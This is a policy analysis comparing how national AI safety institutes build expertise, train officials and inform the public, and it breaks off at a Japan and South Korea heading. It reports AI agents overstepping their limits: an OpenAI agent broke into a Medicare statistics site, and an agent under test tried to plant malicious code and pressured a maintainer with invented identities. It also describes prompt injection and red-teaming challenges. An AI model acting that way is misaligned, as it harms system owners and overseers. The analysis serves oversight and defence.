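The center employs only a small share of the officials who deal with AI. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary published in late October, argues that the government must start rebuilding its expertise now. CNAS (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, had already found that technical expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies while the government was trying to catch up. The three abilities it says the government needs are all difficult to improvise after an emergency has begun: seeing what is coming, changing policy quickly and responding to incidents.

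There is some evidence that the government is losing expertise. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a round of departures from NIST included about ten people from the computer security division, in addition to those whose exits had drawn the most attention. Nick Reese, who formerly worked on AI policy at the Department of Homeland Security, expected NIST to produce less research that industry could use. The fear that the center's probationary employees would be fired probably did harm too, even though the firings never happened. Specialists with offers from AI companies have less reason to take a government job if a memo can put it at risk.

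The clearest example of an effect on daily work comes from the Agriculture Department. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that one of the department's IT officials no longer thinks it can keep a person checking what its AI does. This is one official in one department, and officials have an interest in saying that they are short of staff. Still, the example shows that training people to check an AI system's output does not help much if nobody is left to do it. The department would then over-rely on AI even if every remaining employee knew not to.

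Departures alone do not prove that the government has less AI expertise than before, since agencies may have hired equally good replacements. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed 27 people who had led AI work in federal agencies and found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had. This makes it less likely that these jobs mainly prepare people to switch to the AI industry, but the study does not cover who replaced them. The most useful figure would be the number of AI specialists in each agency before and after the cuts, with a separate count of those who can test a frontier model.

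If the government cannot keep many experts, it could concentrate the few it has on the gravest dangers. Hyperdimensional argues that the federal government should be well equipped to evaluate whether frontier models could help determined attackers cause catastrophic harm. AEI's *America is improvising its way through AI governance* calls for closer collaboration between the companies and the government, especially the national security and intelligence agencies. Both proposals suggest a fairly small body with a narrow task. Such a body could use classified knowledge of weapons that companies lack, and it might attract support from politicians who distrust broader talk of AI safety.

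A security body would be less useful to most officials, because they do not work on national security. An agriculture official deciding whether to trust an AI system needs ordinary advice on errors and testing, which a team that studies biological weapons is unlikely to provide. A security body would also keep more of its results secret. The government could still choose this model, but it would need another agency to help civilian departments and the public.

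### What survives a change of government

The American case is a rare chance to see which kinds of capacity last when a new government dislikes the old one's policy.

| Form of capacity | What happened after January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Biden's executive order on AI | Trump revoked it within a week |
| Testing agreements with companies | The center renegotiated two and added three |
| Guidance and test reports | Old ones remain usable, but new test reports stopped in 2026 |
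| Specialist staff | The feared mass firing did not happen, but people have left since |

Published work is the hardest to take away, because companies and foreign institutes can keep using a test method even if US policy changes. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023, was published before the institute was founded and was still available after it was renamed. In 2025 the Trump administration called for a revision to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but anyone can still use the original. Published work does go out of date, though. A guide to managing risk may be useful for years, but a test report from 2024 is little help in judging the models people use now. Someone also has to maintain testing software and write new tasks once models can do the old ones.

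That requires staff, and staff take much of their knowledge with them when they leave. They know which tests gave misleading results and whom to call at a company when a model does something strange, and they have seldom written all of it down. The world may still benefit from that knowledge if they go to a university or another country's institute, but the American government has to do without it or pay to rebuild it.

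The agreements with companies have lasted longer than one might expect, probably because both sides benefit. Since they are voluntary, they will last only as long as both sides continue to benefit. Asterisk argues more generally that AI laws are brittle if they depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the executive branch, and prefers independent oversight spread across several bodies.

CSIS reports that in October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies asked Congress to establish the institute in law before the end of the year. Congress had not done so when Trump took office. A law could have required the institute to publish a summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days. The administration would then have had to ask Congress to change the law before it could stop the reports. In 2026 an instruction from officials was enough to stop them. A law would not have made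 experts stay, however, and Congress could still have cut the budget.

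## India: an institute told to train officials and raise awareness

Official guidelines in India list the training of officials among the functions of the IndiaAI Safety Institute. Such training is a minor activity for the British institute and was never part of the American institute's job. Indian officials have completed AI courses millions of times, but other organisations make and run those courses.

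### A hub and its partners

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT, announced the institute at the end of January 2025. It is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that funds computing power, data, AI models and training, and has a "Safe and Trusted" pillar. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a hub-and-spoke design, in which universities, research institutes and companies join a central hub and take on projects. Their research is supposed to use Indian data and reflect the country's languages and social conditions. This work is useful because a safeguard that holds in English may fail in Tamil or Odia, and the British and American institutes are unlikely to do it for India.

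The announcement covered research but not training. The Mission had already chosen eight projects on responsible AI, and it invited proposals for more, on labelling AI-generated content, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress tests and deepfake detection. Because the Mission chose the first eight before the institute was operating, it is hard to separate the institute's output from the Mission's.

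The institute's staff and money are just as hard to separate from those of its partners and the Mission. Britain's institute employs more than 100 technical specialists, whereas in a hub-and-spoke design the partners probably employ most of the researchers. According to *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026), the Mission has a five-year budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees (about 104 billion rupees, or a little over $1 billion). More than 40 percent goes to computing. An equal split of the rest would give each of the six other pillars less than a tenth of the total, but Sahdev cites an analyst who thinks they are getting little funding attention. The institute would also have to share its pillar's money with the research projects.

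In the autumn of 2026, some observers were still waiting for a fully fledged institute. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion article published on 1 October, 20 months after the minister had announced one, warned that if India waits, others will define what AI safety means for the developing world. A week later, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the technical university IIT Jodhpur, pointed out that India lacks its own benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare models (Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026)). This gap affects training as well as research, because an instructor can show officials how a model fails in Hindi or on Indian case files only if someone has measured those failures.

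### What the guidelines ask for

The institute's training task comes from the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh and colleagues, 2025). A committee set up by the electronics ministry completed the guidelines in November 2025. The committee saw no need for a separate AI law yet and wanted existing regulators, such as the central bank, to apply existing laws to AI in their sectors, with the institute supplying technical expertise.

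Training matters more in India than it would in a country with a specialised AI regulator, because a bank supervisor, for example, has to police the models behind lending decisions even without understanding them. The committee wrote that officials and regulators often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate AI purchases, manage risks or oversee how public bodies use AI.

The committee therefore asked for courses to help officials, regulators and civil servants follow developments in AI, buy AI systems well and use them responsibly. It wanted police, cybercrime units and prosecutors to learn to detect, investigate and resolve crimes that involve AI. For the public, it asked for regular training and publicity campaigns about AI's capabilities and risks. It also wanted more training in smaller cities and vocational institutes.

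The chapter with these requests does not assign them to anyone. A later chapter suggests ten functions for the institute, including to "conduct training programs on AI safety to build awareness and institutional capacity". However, when the committee asked the government to give the institute adequate resources, it listed research, draft standards, test methods, international cooperation and technical guidance, but not training. If the institute ran short of money, it could easily justify cutting the courses first. Kavita Bhatia, the Mission's chief operating officer at the time, sat on the committee, so the request came partly from people who knew what resources the institute had.

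The action plan lists awareness and training programmes for citizens and regulators among its short-term measures. The expected result is better "societal trust and literacy on AI". Literacy is a sensible goal, but aiming for trust is risky because a campaign can raise trust in systems that do not deserve it. That would count as success under the plan, even though it would make over-reliance worse.

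The timing also makes the programmes harder to evaluate. The committee wanted a national database of AI incidents, but expected it to start working only in the medium term, after the awareness programmes had begun. The government would have no count of harms from before the programmes to compare with later figures.

Training remains on the government's agenda. In October 2026 Vaishnaw promised a draft paper on AI regulation within 30 days and said its themes would include skills, safety and security (Business Standard, *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days*, 2026).

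### Who teaches the officials

Most of the training for which the government publishes figures runs through iGOT Karmayogi, an online platform for government employees. It is part of Mission Karmayogi, a civil service reform that the government approved in September 2020, more than four years before it announced the safety institute. By August 2026 the platform had more than 17 million registered users and over 5,600 courses on all subjects, according to Webindia123's *Over 1.7 crore users registered on iGOT Karmayogi platform* (2026), which reports a minister's written reply to parliament.

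The government's *Indicative List of AI courses* (March 2026) lists 19 suggested courses and their providers. The providers include the technical universities IIT Madras and IIT Hyderabad, Microsoft, the Wadhwani Foundation and, through the teaching company Coursera, several American universities. The IndiaAI Mission provides English and Hindi versions of YUVA AI for All, a course for the general public, but the safety institute is not listed as a provider.

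Most of the courses are short. Fifteen of the 19 are on iGOT itself rather than Coursera, and about half of those take less than 80 minutes. The shortest course, on using AI responsibly in administration, is in Hindi and takes 44 minutes. That is long enough to tell officials that an AI system can invent a legal reference, but it leaves them little time to practise spotting invented ones.

OpenAI will also help to teach AI skills across India's civil service, under an agreement it signed in October 2026 with Karmayogi Bharat, the body that runs the platform (Rediff, *Karmayogi Bharat And OpenAI Partner For AI Capacity Building In Civil Services*, 2026). The company knows its models' weaknesses better than a university does, but it also wants governments to use them, the same conflict of interest as in Google's partnership with the British government. The safety institute would be an obvious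 choice to balance this by writing the lessons on what goes wrong.

### Counting enrolments

The figures usually cited for iGOT's AI courses come from a statement that Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for electronics and IT, made to the upper house of parliament on 13 March 2026. FinTech BizNews' *AI Capabilities Fit To Local Languages, Use-Cases* (2026) reprinted the statement with the titles of all the courses. Jitendra Singh, the minister of state for personnel, gave newer figures to the lower house in the summer.

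| iGOT courses on AI and emerging technologies | March 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Courses | 176 | 218 |
| Enrolments | 7,299,149 | Over 73 million |
| Completions | 5,379,235 | Over 33.5 million |
| Completions per 100 enrolments | 74 | 46 |

The August enrolment figure may be wrong. It is 7.3 crore (73 million), ten times the March figure of 73 lakh (7.3 million), so somebody may have mixed up the units. The report that Webindia123 carried also gives the number of certificates for all courses as "14.29", with no unit.

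However, enrolments cannot have stayed at 7.3 million, because completions would then be more than four times enrolments. The completions figure looks more reliable. Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Prioritising AI, Digital Skills Training for Civil Servants* reported over 33 million from another of Singh's replies a week earlier, although both figures come from the same ministry. Completions therefore probably did rise about sixfold in five months, but the 46 percent completion rate is doubtful.

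None of these numbers is a count of people, since an official who signs up for ten courses adds ten enrolments. A training campaign for civil servants from 2 to 10 April gives an idea of the difference. News On AIR's *SĀDHANA Saptah 2026 recorded over 3.18 crore course completions* (2026) reported that over 4.6 million employees finished at least one course during the campaign and completed 31.8 million in total, or about seven each. At that rate, the 5.38 million completions of AI courses in the March statement would have come from about 780,000 people. This is a rough estimate, since the campaign covered all subjects and encouraged people to take many courses in a short time.

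About 3.66 million individual employees took at least one AI-related course during the nine-day campaign, though some may not have finished. That is roughly a fifth of the platform's registered users, and several thousand times as many people as the British institute's training reached.

The completion rate of 74 percent in March is also unusually high, because people abandon most free online courses. In another Indian government programme, Skilling for AI Readiness, only 13 percent of 230,000 enrolled learners had earned a certificate, according to TelecomLive's *Only 13% of 2.3 lakh enrolled learners in govt’s AI courses certified*. Officials considered this normal for free courses open to everyone.

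One likely reason for the difference is that central government employees must now complete prescribed courses on iGOT every year, and their performance appraisals record whether they did. This gives them a good reason to finish a course whether or not it is any good. The rule covers prescribed courses in general, so it may explain only part of the AI figures.

Compulsory training has the advantage of also reaching officials who paste confidential files into chatbots and see no problem with it.

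### Using AI and judging AI

The statement's list of 176 titles shows that the figures cover much more than AI. About a third of the courses are on cybersecurity and do not mention AI in their titles. Others teach database programming, blockchain or semiconductor manufacturing. Number 56 is "Process of Recoupment in Indian Railways". Nine titles appear twice. Two days before the statement, the personnel ministry counted only 105 courses on AI and emerging technologies (Department of Personnel & Training, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Central Government Ministries/Departments*, 2026). The two ministries probably defined "emerging technologies" differently.

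Many of the courses on AI teach people to use it, such as "AI for Presentations", "ChatGPT and Generative AI tools for Government Officials" and "AI Using Google Bard and ChatGPT for Beginners" (Google renamed Bard in early 2024). About a dozen titles concern ethics, responsible use, law or governance. None contains the words "AI safety" or mentions testing a model, and only one mentions procurement, although the guidelines had called for training in how to buy AI systems.

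Suppose an official has to deal with 200 letters of complaint from citizens. A course on using AI would teach her to summarise them in a minute with a chatbot. A course on AI safety would teach her to ask how often the summaries leave out something important, whether this happens more often with letters in less common languages, and who would notice if a complaint about a poisoned well were left out. She would also learn what test results to demand from the supplier before her department buys the system. If she takes only the first course, she may get through more letters but miss more of the urgent ones.

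The two types of courses overlap, and one such as "AI in Government" may well include an hour on risks. But enrolment in "AI for Presentations" is little evidence that officials have become better at recognising dangerous AI systems.

The cybersecurity courses are relevant because the guidelines also asked for better police work, and at least six of the titles are about cybercrime investigation or digital forensics. A detective looking for a fraudster who used a cloned voice still has to trace a phone number and a bank account, and these courses may help with that. They are less likely to explain how to tell whether the recording is synthetic. The institute could help with this if the projects on deepfake detection produce a tool that police stations can use.

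### A course for everyone

YUVA AI for All comes closest to the public programme that the guidelines called for. News On AIR describes it as a free six-module course that takes about four and a half hours and ends with a government certificate. Jaspreet Bindra and Anuj Magazine of the firm AI & Beyond created it for the Mission, according to IndiaAI.

The government has announced two targets. PIB's *YUVA AI for All a significant step towards democratising access to AI* (2026), a release from the government's press office, set a goal in January of one million learners in the following year. The larger target is ten million citizens, which PIB was still using in February. Prasada's statement in March reported 128,848 enrolments and 83,010 completions (64 percent) for the English and Hindi versions on iGOT.

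| Compared with | Enrolments | Completions |
|---|---|---|
| One million learners in a year | 13 percent | 8 percent |
| Ten million citizens | 1.3 percent | 0.8 percent |
| India's population of over 1.4 billion | About 1 person in 11,000 | About 1 person in 17,000 |

These percentages understate the course's reach because it is also available on other platforms, including FutureSkills Prime for professional skills and DIKSHA for schools. The literacy programme launched in January, and reaching 13 percent of the one-year target through a single platform two months later was a reasonable start.

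But iGOT is a platform for government employees, so its figures are of very little use for judging how many members of the public took the course. The 128,848 enrolments presumably came mostly from officials, and equal less than 1 percent of the platform's 15 million users at the time. The number of farmers, shopkeepers or pensioners who took the course would have to come from the other platforms.

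Even if the course met its target and ten million people finished it, only about one Indian in 140 would have a certificate. The rest would depend on the publicity campaigns that the committee recommended, or on what they heard from relatives who had taken the course.

### What the institute can take credit for

The safety institute deserves little credit for any of these enrolments. Mission Karmayogi and its platform are older than the institute, universities, companies and foundations provide most of the suggested courses, and an outside firm created YUVA AI for All. The IndiaAI Mission deserves credit for commissioning that course, but the institute is only one part of the Mission. The institute's staff or partners may have advised on some courses without being listed as providers. Crediting it with more than that would require knowing which lessons it wrote or which officials it taught.

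The published figures also cover only reach and completion, so they do not show whether officials learned anything or work differently. In March, a member of parliament asked the government whether it had set measurable outcomes for the use of AI in decisions, public services and complaint handling. The Department of Personnel & Training named no outcomes in its reply, which gave the number of courses and users and a summary of the data protection law.

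The government has a way to measure learning. Since July 2025, central government employees have had to complete at least half of their prescribed courses and then sit a "comprehensive assessment", according to the Department of Personnel & Training's *Extension of last date for Completion of Mandatory Courses and Comprehensive Assessment* (2026). If the assessment includes questions on AI, the department could publish the scores for those questions separately. To measure what employees learned, it would also need their scores from before the course.

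Changes in behaviour are harder to detect, but a platform with 17 million accounts is large enough for a randomised trial of a course on buying AI systems. Reviewers who do not know who took the course could then check whether participants' contracts require test results from the supplier more often than other officials' contracts do.

Researchers could test police training by comparing how many AI-enabled frauds officers solve in districts that get a course early and in districts that get it later. But Singh told parliament in August that the portal does not record which district its users work in.

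## Australia: an institute that leaves public information to another agency

Australia's safety institute advises officials, while the National AI Centre, which promotes the use of AI, informs businesses and the public. The government divided the work this way before the institute opened. In India, by contrast, a government committee suggested that the safety institute train officials, but other organisations ended up doing most of the training.

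### What the ministerial papers planned

The government announced the institute on 25 November 2025 and released internal papers about its design under freedom of information law in July 2026. According to the papers, *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), the institute gets A$29.8 million over four years and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. It is a branch of the department and hires under the public service's established procedures, whereas the British institute needed an exemption to recruit quickly enough.

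The institute has three functions. It monitors and tests advanced AI. It shares what it learns across government and tracks what agencies and regulators do about the risks. It also works with experts in Australia and abroad on how to develop and govern AI safely. Four teams divide up the work:

| Team | Main work |
|---|---|
| Emerging AI Risks | Follows new developments and harms that are already occurring |
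| Technical AI Safety Evaluation | Tests advanced systems and studies how they fail |
| AI Risk Advisory | Advises agencies and regulators, and consults outside experts and the intelligence agencies |
| AI Regulatory Engagement | Handles requests from public bodies and tracks whether they act on risks |

The institute has no statutory powers and "will not offer a public advisory service". Under the National AI Plan's chapter *Keep Australians safe*, it only gives independent advice to the regulators who enforce the law. Early coverage suggested a stronger body. *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance* (Pollock, 2025) listed making companies obey Australian law among the actions the institute would support.

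Pollock's list of tasks also included guidance for the public, through channels such as the National AI Centre. By February 2026 the centre had become the "primary channel" for reaching industry and the public, and it was to write the guidance itself. The department's reason was that the centre already had the contacts and platforms. The institute and the centre are both part of the department, so they answer to the same ministers.

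Suppose the evaluation team finds that hidden text on a web page can make a popular AI agent forward a company's invoices to a stranger. The risk team looks for cases in Australia. The advisory team explains the problem to the privacy regulator and to government agencies that use the agent. The engagement team records what each promises to do and later checks whether they did it. Meanwhile, the institute passes its findings to the National AI Centre, which writes advice for businesses and the public. Only the regulator can issue binding orders, and only if existing law covers the problem.

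The tracking is the most promising part of this design for judging whether the institute works. The institute could publish, for example, that agencies had dealt with 25 of 40 risks within a year, whereas the British figures on briefings and the Indian figures on enrolments do not show whether officials acted differently. The department also planned to define performance indicators and design a monitoring and evaluation framework, but the institute mentions neither on the web page about its goals and work.

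### From a research report to advice for businesses

At least one piece of research has followed the planned route. In August 2026 the institute released its first publication, a study of the risks that arise when AI agents interact. The department had commissioned it from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. According to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026), the study sorts these risks by how much control anyone has over the agents and identifies who could apply which safeguards.

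A manager at the National AI Centre then explained the study to businesses in *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026), which replaces the study's technical categories with everyday situations and adds advice for each.

| Category in the study | Explanation for businesses | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | All the agents belong to one organisation | Evaluate them together, because agents that are safe individually can fail as a group |
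| Federated governance | A company's agent places an order with a supplier's agent | Agree on safeguards, monitoring and escalation first |
| Open environments | An agent looks for the best price on the web and meets unknown agents | Assume that it might be attacked, and limit what it can access |

This is a good translation that keeps the warnings. But it was an easy case, because the study was about types of risk and no company had reason to object to its publication. The institute's own tests of a named model would be a harder case.

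Solomon promised further guidance on agents. The National AI Centre takes longer to write it because staff first interview, survey or meet with organisations that use AI. The centre's *AI best practice and guidance program* scheduled this work on agents for July to September, and invited organisations to sessions from late August. In October, Dynamic Business' *Letting AI act for you* relayed advice for businesses from the government's cyber security agency, which was to start small and give agents more access only as trust builds.

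None of this shows how many businesses read or followed the guidance. The centre already has a monthly survey of small and medium-sized businesses, so it could ask those that use agents whether they restrict what the agents can access. If it sent the guidance to a random half of these businesses beforehand, it could also find out whether the guidance changed what they do.

### The Medicare breach

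By July 2026 the institute had begun testing frontier models and set up research partnerships with CSIRO, the national science agency, according to the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. It has signed memorandums of understanding with AI developers, and Australia has taken part in several joint tests with other countries.

A breach by an OpenAI agent was a more revealing test of the design. In June the agent, which was supposed to research medical spending, broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the government's response from emails and text messages. On 10 September OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later and spent the next few days checking the security weakness.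 The AI Safety Institute and the Prime Minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

The institute did not know about the incident, so it could not advise anyone on it. Services Australia seems to have treated the email as an ordinary report of a software flaw, although OpenAI had written that one of its models had found a way to run commands on the server. A short course could teach the officials who read such reports to recognise an AI incident and call the institute.

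PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the government's procedures suited malicious cyberattacks but not novel incidents like this one, and that agencies needed to share information better. The institute was one of the bodies that ran the review, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so it was partly assessing arrangements that included it.

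On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a separate AI safety regulator. It is to enforce standards, with financial penalties, for every frontier AI company that operates in Australia (Associated Press, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists six planned duties for companies, including telling the government about incidents and allowing independent assessment of their models. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. The institute would then be able to advise a regulator that can act on its findings, and its testers might gain access that companies can now refuse.

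### Trust and money

The Australian government presents safety work as a way to get more people to use AI, arguing that strong safeguards build trust and that trust gives people and businesses the confidence to adopt the technology. The National AI Centre's survey, which Dynamic Business also reports, gives this some support. Between December 2025 and February 2026, 43 percent of small and medium-sized businesses said they used AI to some extent. Of the businesses that did not plan to use it, around 65 percent chose an answer that covered both distrust of AI's decisions and personal preference, so the share that distrusted AI may be much smaller.

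Even real distrust is sometimes justified. An accountant who cannot check an AI agent's tax calculations has good reason not to use it yet. Judging public information by adoption rates would have the same flaw as India's goal of raising trust, because a campaign that persuaded her to use an unreliable agent would count as a success.

Critics mostly welcome the institute and want it expanded. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, asks whether the budget is enough and reports that a safety forum in Sydney strongly supported a much larger one. Her figures imply annual budgets of about A$7.5 million for Australia's institute, A$10 million for Canada's and A$11 million for Singapore's. The British institute gets roughly 15 times as much as Australia's. Australia spends about the same per resident as Canada, but the cost of testing a model doesn't depend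 on a country's population.

Weatherall, a law professor, also wants a broader public conversation about AI, a legal duty of care for online services, and help for people who lack digital access, none of which a larger testing team would achieve.

Researchers also disagree about what the institute should work on. Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland said in Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI safety institute* that the institute's leader should focus on frontier AI, because other parts of government already dealt with current risks and adoption. Kate Conroy, who now heads the institute, plans to work on both frontier risks and the harms Australians already experience, especially harms to vulnerable people.

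### Germany: a laboratory or a public institution?

Germany is having the same argument before its institute opens. The industry association Bitkom wants a research body that studies only the threats frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want the remit to include privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in workplaces, healthcare, public services and policing. Wählisch describes this as a choice between a specialist laboratory and a public institution that examines how AI affects society.

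The choice largely determines how much the institute would have to tell the public. Suppose a hospital's AI system regularly underestimates how ill older patients are. Bitkom's laboratory would probably never look at it, but DFKI's institution might, and patients and doctors would then need to hear the result. A laboratory that finds a new way to attack banks should first tell the banks, the developer and the security agencies, because an early public warning could help criminals.

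A narrow remit would let a small staff become very good at one difficult job, and existing authorities already deal with matters such as privacy. But those authorities may not be able to test a hospital's AI system, and a laboratory that works only on national security would not help them. Both sides also have an interest in the outcome, since Bitkom's members would face less scrutiny under a narrow remit and research centres like DFKI would get more work under a wide one.

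Australia's arrangement suggests a compromise in which the institute advises authorities on many kinds of harm and another agency informs the public. Germany has not yet decided when its institute should inform the public, or which authority can demand changes after the institute finds a serious threat.

### Should the testers speak for themselves?

The best argument for separating testing from public information in Australia is that testers are scarce. If each employee costs A$250,000 a year, the institute's budget pays for about 30 people and no computing. Moving five of them to public information would take up a sixth of the staff, and people who are good at breaking a model's safeguards are not necessarily good at explaining them to small-business owners. The National AI Centre also has AI.gov.au, a website that opened in May 2026 with guidance for businesses and non-profit organisations,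 according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches national AI platform ‘AI.gov.au’*.

But the National AI Centre has a conflict of interest. It describes its focus as "practical uptake", which means helping organisations move from curiosity about AI to using it productively. Accidents deter businesses, so the centre has good reasons to explain how to use an agent safely, though less reason to advise against using one at all. Its advice on interacting agents was frank about the dangers, but giving that advice did not require the centre to discourage any particular product.

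The centre may also fail to reach much of the public. It describes itself as helping organisations, and it consults companies, non-profits and experts. A pensioner who gets a call in her grandson's cloned voice is unlikely to look for help on a website about adopting AI. Other agencies may warn her, but then the institute's findings have to reach those agencies as well.

The argument that testers should keep quiet to protect their access to models is less convincing. Wählisch points out that an institute may lose a company's cooperation if it criticises the company too forcefully. But a developer would know where the criticism came from even if the National AI Centre published it. Companies can also mention government testing in their own reports without disclosing what the testers found, and if such an account is misleading, the testers are best placed to correct it.

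AI safety institutes also have to be able to report their own mistakes. In July 2026 an agent that the British institute was testing tried to insert malicious code into a real software project, and invented identities to pressure the person in charge of it. The institute had given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored it. The institute disclosed the incident itself so that other testers could learn from it. An agency that promotes AI might not have known enough to explain what went wrong.

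It makes sense for the institute to publish its findings and for the centre to explain what businesses should do about them. The findings are more urgent, and useful advice may take weeks of consultation. Australia's rule against a public advisory service appears to allow this division, since the institute published the study on agents under its own name.

It is less certain whether the institute could publish something unwelcome. It is a branch of a ministry that wants Australians to use more AI, and in the United States an instruction from officials was enough to stop the reports. Wählisch recommends that Germany give its institute stable funding and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings. Australia could guarantee the same freedom in the AI legislation it plans for 2027.

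## Singapore, Japan, South Korea and the International Network: joint tests, guides and help for other governments

Singapore teaches people to test AI mainly by letting them attack it. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital industry, has twice brought together teams from across Asia to look for AI failures in their own languages, after lessons on how to do it. IMDA is a parent body of Singapore's AI safety institute, which grew out of a research centre founded in 2022 with S$50 million, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*.

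### A contest that began with lessons

IMDA ran the first challenge in November and December 2024 with Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology took part in person, and more than 300 people joined online. The experts came from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. They looked for cultural stereotypes in four language models: Claude, Llama, Aya and Singapore's own SEA-LION.

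In online workshops before the contest, each team chose the three kinds of bias that mattered most in its country. India also named caste as a priority, and South Korea named physical appearance. IMDA then asked participants to write prompts as ordinary users would. The scoring rewarded variety. It also rewarded prompts that worked at the first attempt, because single prompts are easier to turn into an automated test. Annotators followed a written guide to decide which of a model's answers were harmful.

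According to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024), participants had three and a half hours of training in red-teaming, prompt writing and annotation, and heard talks by Meta and Google. The next day they had four hours to attack the models. Each country sent five red teamers and one annotator.

The red teamers found 1,335 biased answers, about 30 each, and 86 percent took only one prompt. About 69 percent came from prompts in regional languages, even though the first two of the four hours were for English only. This suggests that safeguards are weaker in those languages, but IMDA notes that the participants' language skills affected the result. Impressions also differed between teams, with those from India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore finding it easier to get harmful answers in English. The totals exclude failed attempts, so they don't show how often an ordinary user would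 get a biased answer.

The challenge was short for a training event, and many teams complained about faults in the contest software. Participants suggested inviting students and volunteers who had more time to write careful prompts and analyse the answers. Contestants are rewarded for finding many failures quickly, but government testers also have to work out how common a failure is and whether it matters.

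The best sign that the participants had learned something lasting would be their institutes repeating the exercise at home. IMDA reported that IndiaAI was looking into a similar exercise covering more Indian languages. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) argues that most states that develop AI could copy the method. Organisers of the challenge helped write the paper, and they naturally think well of the challenge. The paper also describes an American exercise that was open to every adult resident and enrolled 457 people, so a public invitation alone does not turn red-teaming into mass education.

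### The second challenge

In January 2026 more than 80 people from 14 countries came to Singapore for a second challenge. Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and the Philippines took part for the first time. This time participants scored points by getting simulated applications, such as chatbots, to reveal secret data.

IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes a training session in which participants learned how such applications work and practised breaking a sample one that got harder at each level. They then had three hours for seven puzzles in English and the same seven in a regional language. Everyone solved at least one puzzle in each language, but only six people solved them all.

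This is better evidence of skill than a certificate for finishing an online course, but it is weak evidence that the training worked, since some participants were already AI researchers or cybersecurity specialists. To check whether the training helped, IMDA could have given everyone one puzzle before the lesson and a similar one afterwards.

The report sorts the attacks into four types. The first type succeeded 22 percent of the time in English and 53 percent in regional languages. The rates for the second were 48 and 59 percent, those for the third were almost the same in both, and the fourth succeeded more often in English (38 percent against 26). The simple averages across the four types are 38 percent in English and 46 percent in regional languages. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026), many of whose readers work in government, described the applications as "far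 more secure" in English. That description fits only one of the four types, and an official who believed it might not test an English chatbot that is also easy to break. The organisers had built the applications as puzzles, so none of these rates applies directly to products on the market.

The event also reached officials who did not compete. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) lists observers from public bodies in Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and the Philippines, and from the French and South Korean safety institutes. They could see, for example, that a participant who needed more than an hour to extract data from an application in English got it instantly in Khmer. One case is weak evidence about Khmer, but it would give a Cambodian official a good reason to ask a supplier for test results in Khmer. Erica Liaw of IMDA told GovInsider that such exercises help build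 testing skills across ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries.

### Testing tools for companies

Singapore also offers companies software, written advice and practical help. Its Moonshot software includes many ready-made benchmarks. In February 2025 IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, started a pilot in which organisations tested the AI applications they were using. Lessons from the pilot went into a "starter kit" for testing, which the government presented that May, according to GovInsider's *Singapore releases starter kit with key insights on GenAI implementation* (2025). In July the pilot became a standing "sandbox" that also covers AI agents and data leaks (Techgoondu's *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents prompt injections* (2025)).

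The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that participants in the pilot found it hard to decide what to test. They seldom used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for offensive or dangerous content in applications for customers, and mostly made their own test sets. Software therefore solves only part of the problem. One participant, Changi General Hospital, tested an AI application that handles medical reports. A general benchmark would be unlikely to show whether such an application leaves out a patient's allergy, so doctors would have to compare its output with real reports.

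The Thai bank Kasikornbank used the sandbox to test a chatbot that explains insurance and other benefits to its staff. The bank's technology company expected a routine check. The testers wrote to the chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Latin letters. When they asked in Thai about the stock exchange, the chatbot named particular securities in a way that readers could take as investment advice.

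The bank learned about a specific fault in a product it was already using, something most courses on AI risk cannot teach. But companies volunteer for the sandbox, so participants are probably more careful than average. The AI Verify Foundation has since published case studies from fields such as recruitment, education and legal services, and more than 200 people came to its reception in 2026 (AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026)). The number of participants who test the next version of their application without help would be a more useful figure than attendance.

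### Japan and South Korea

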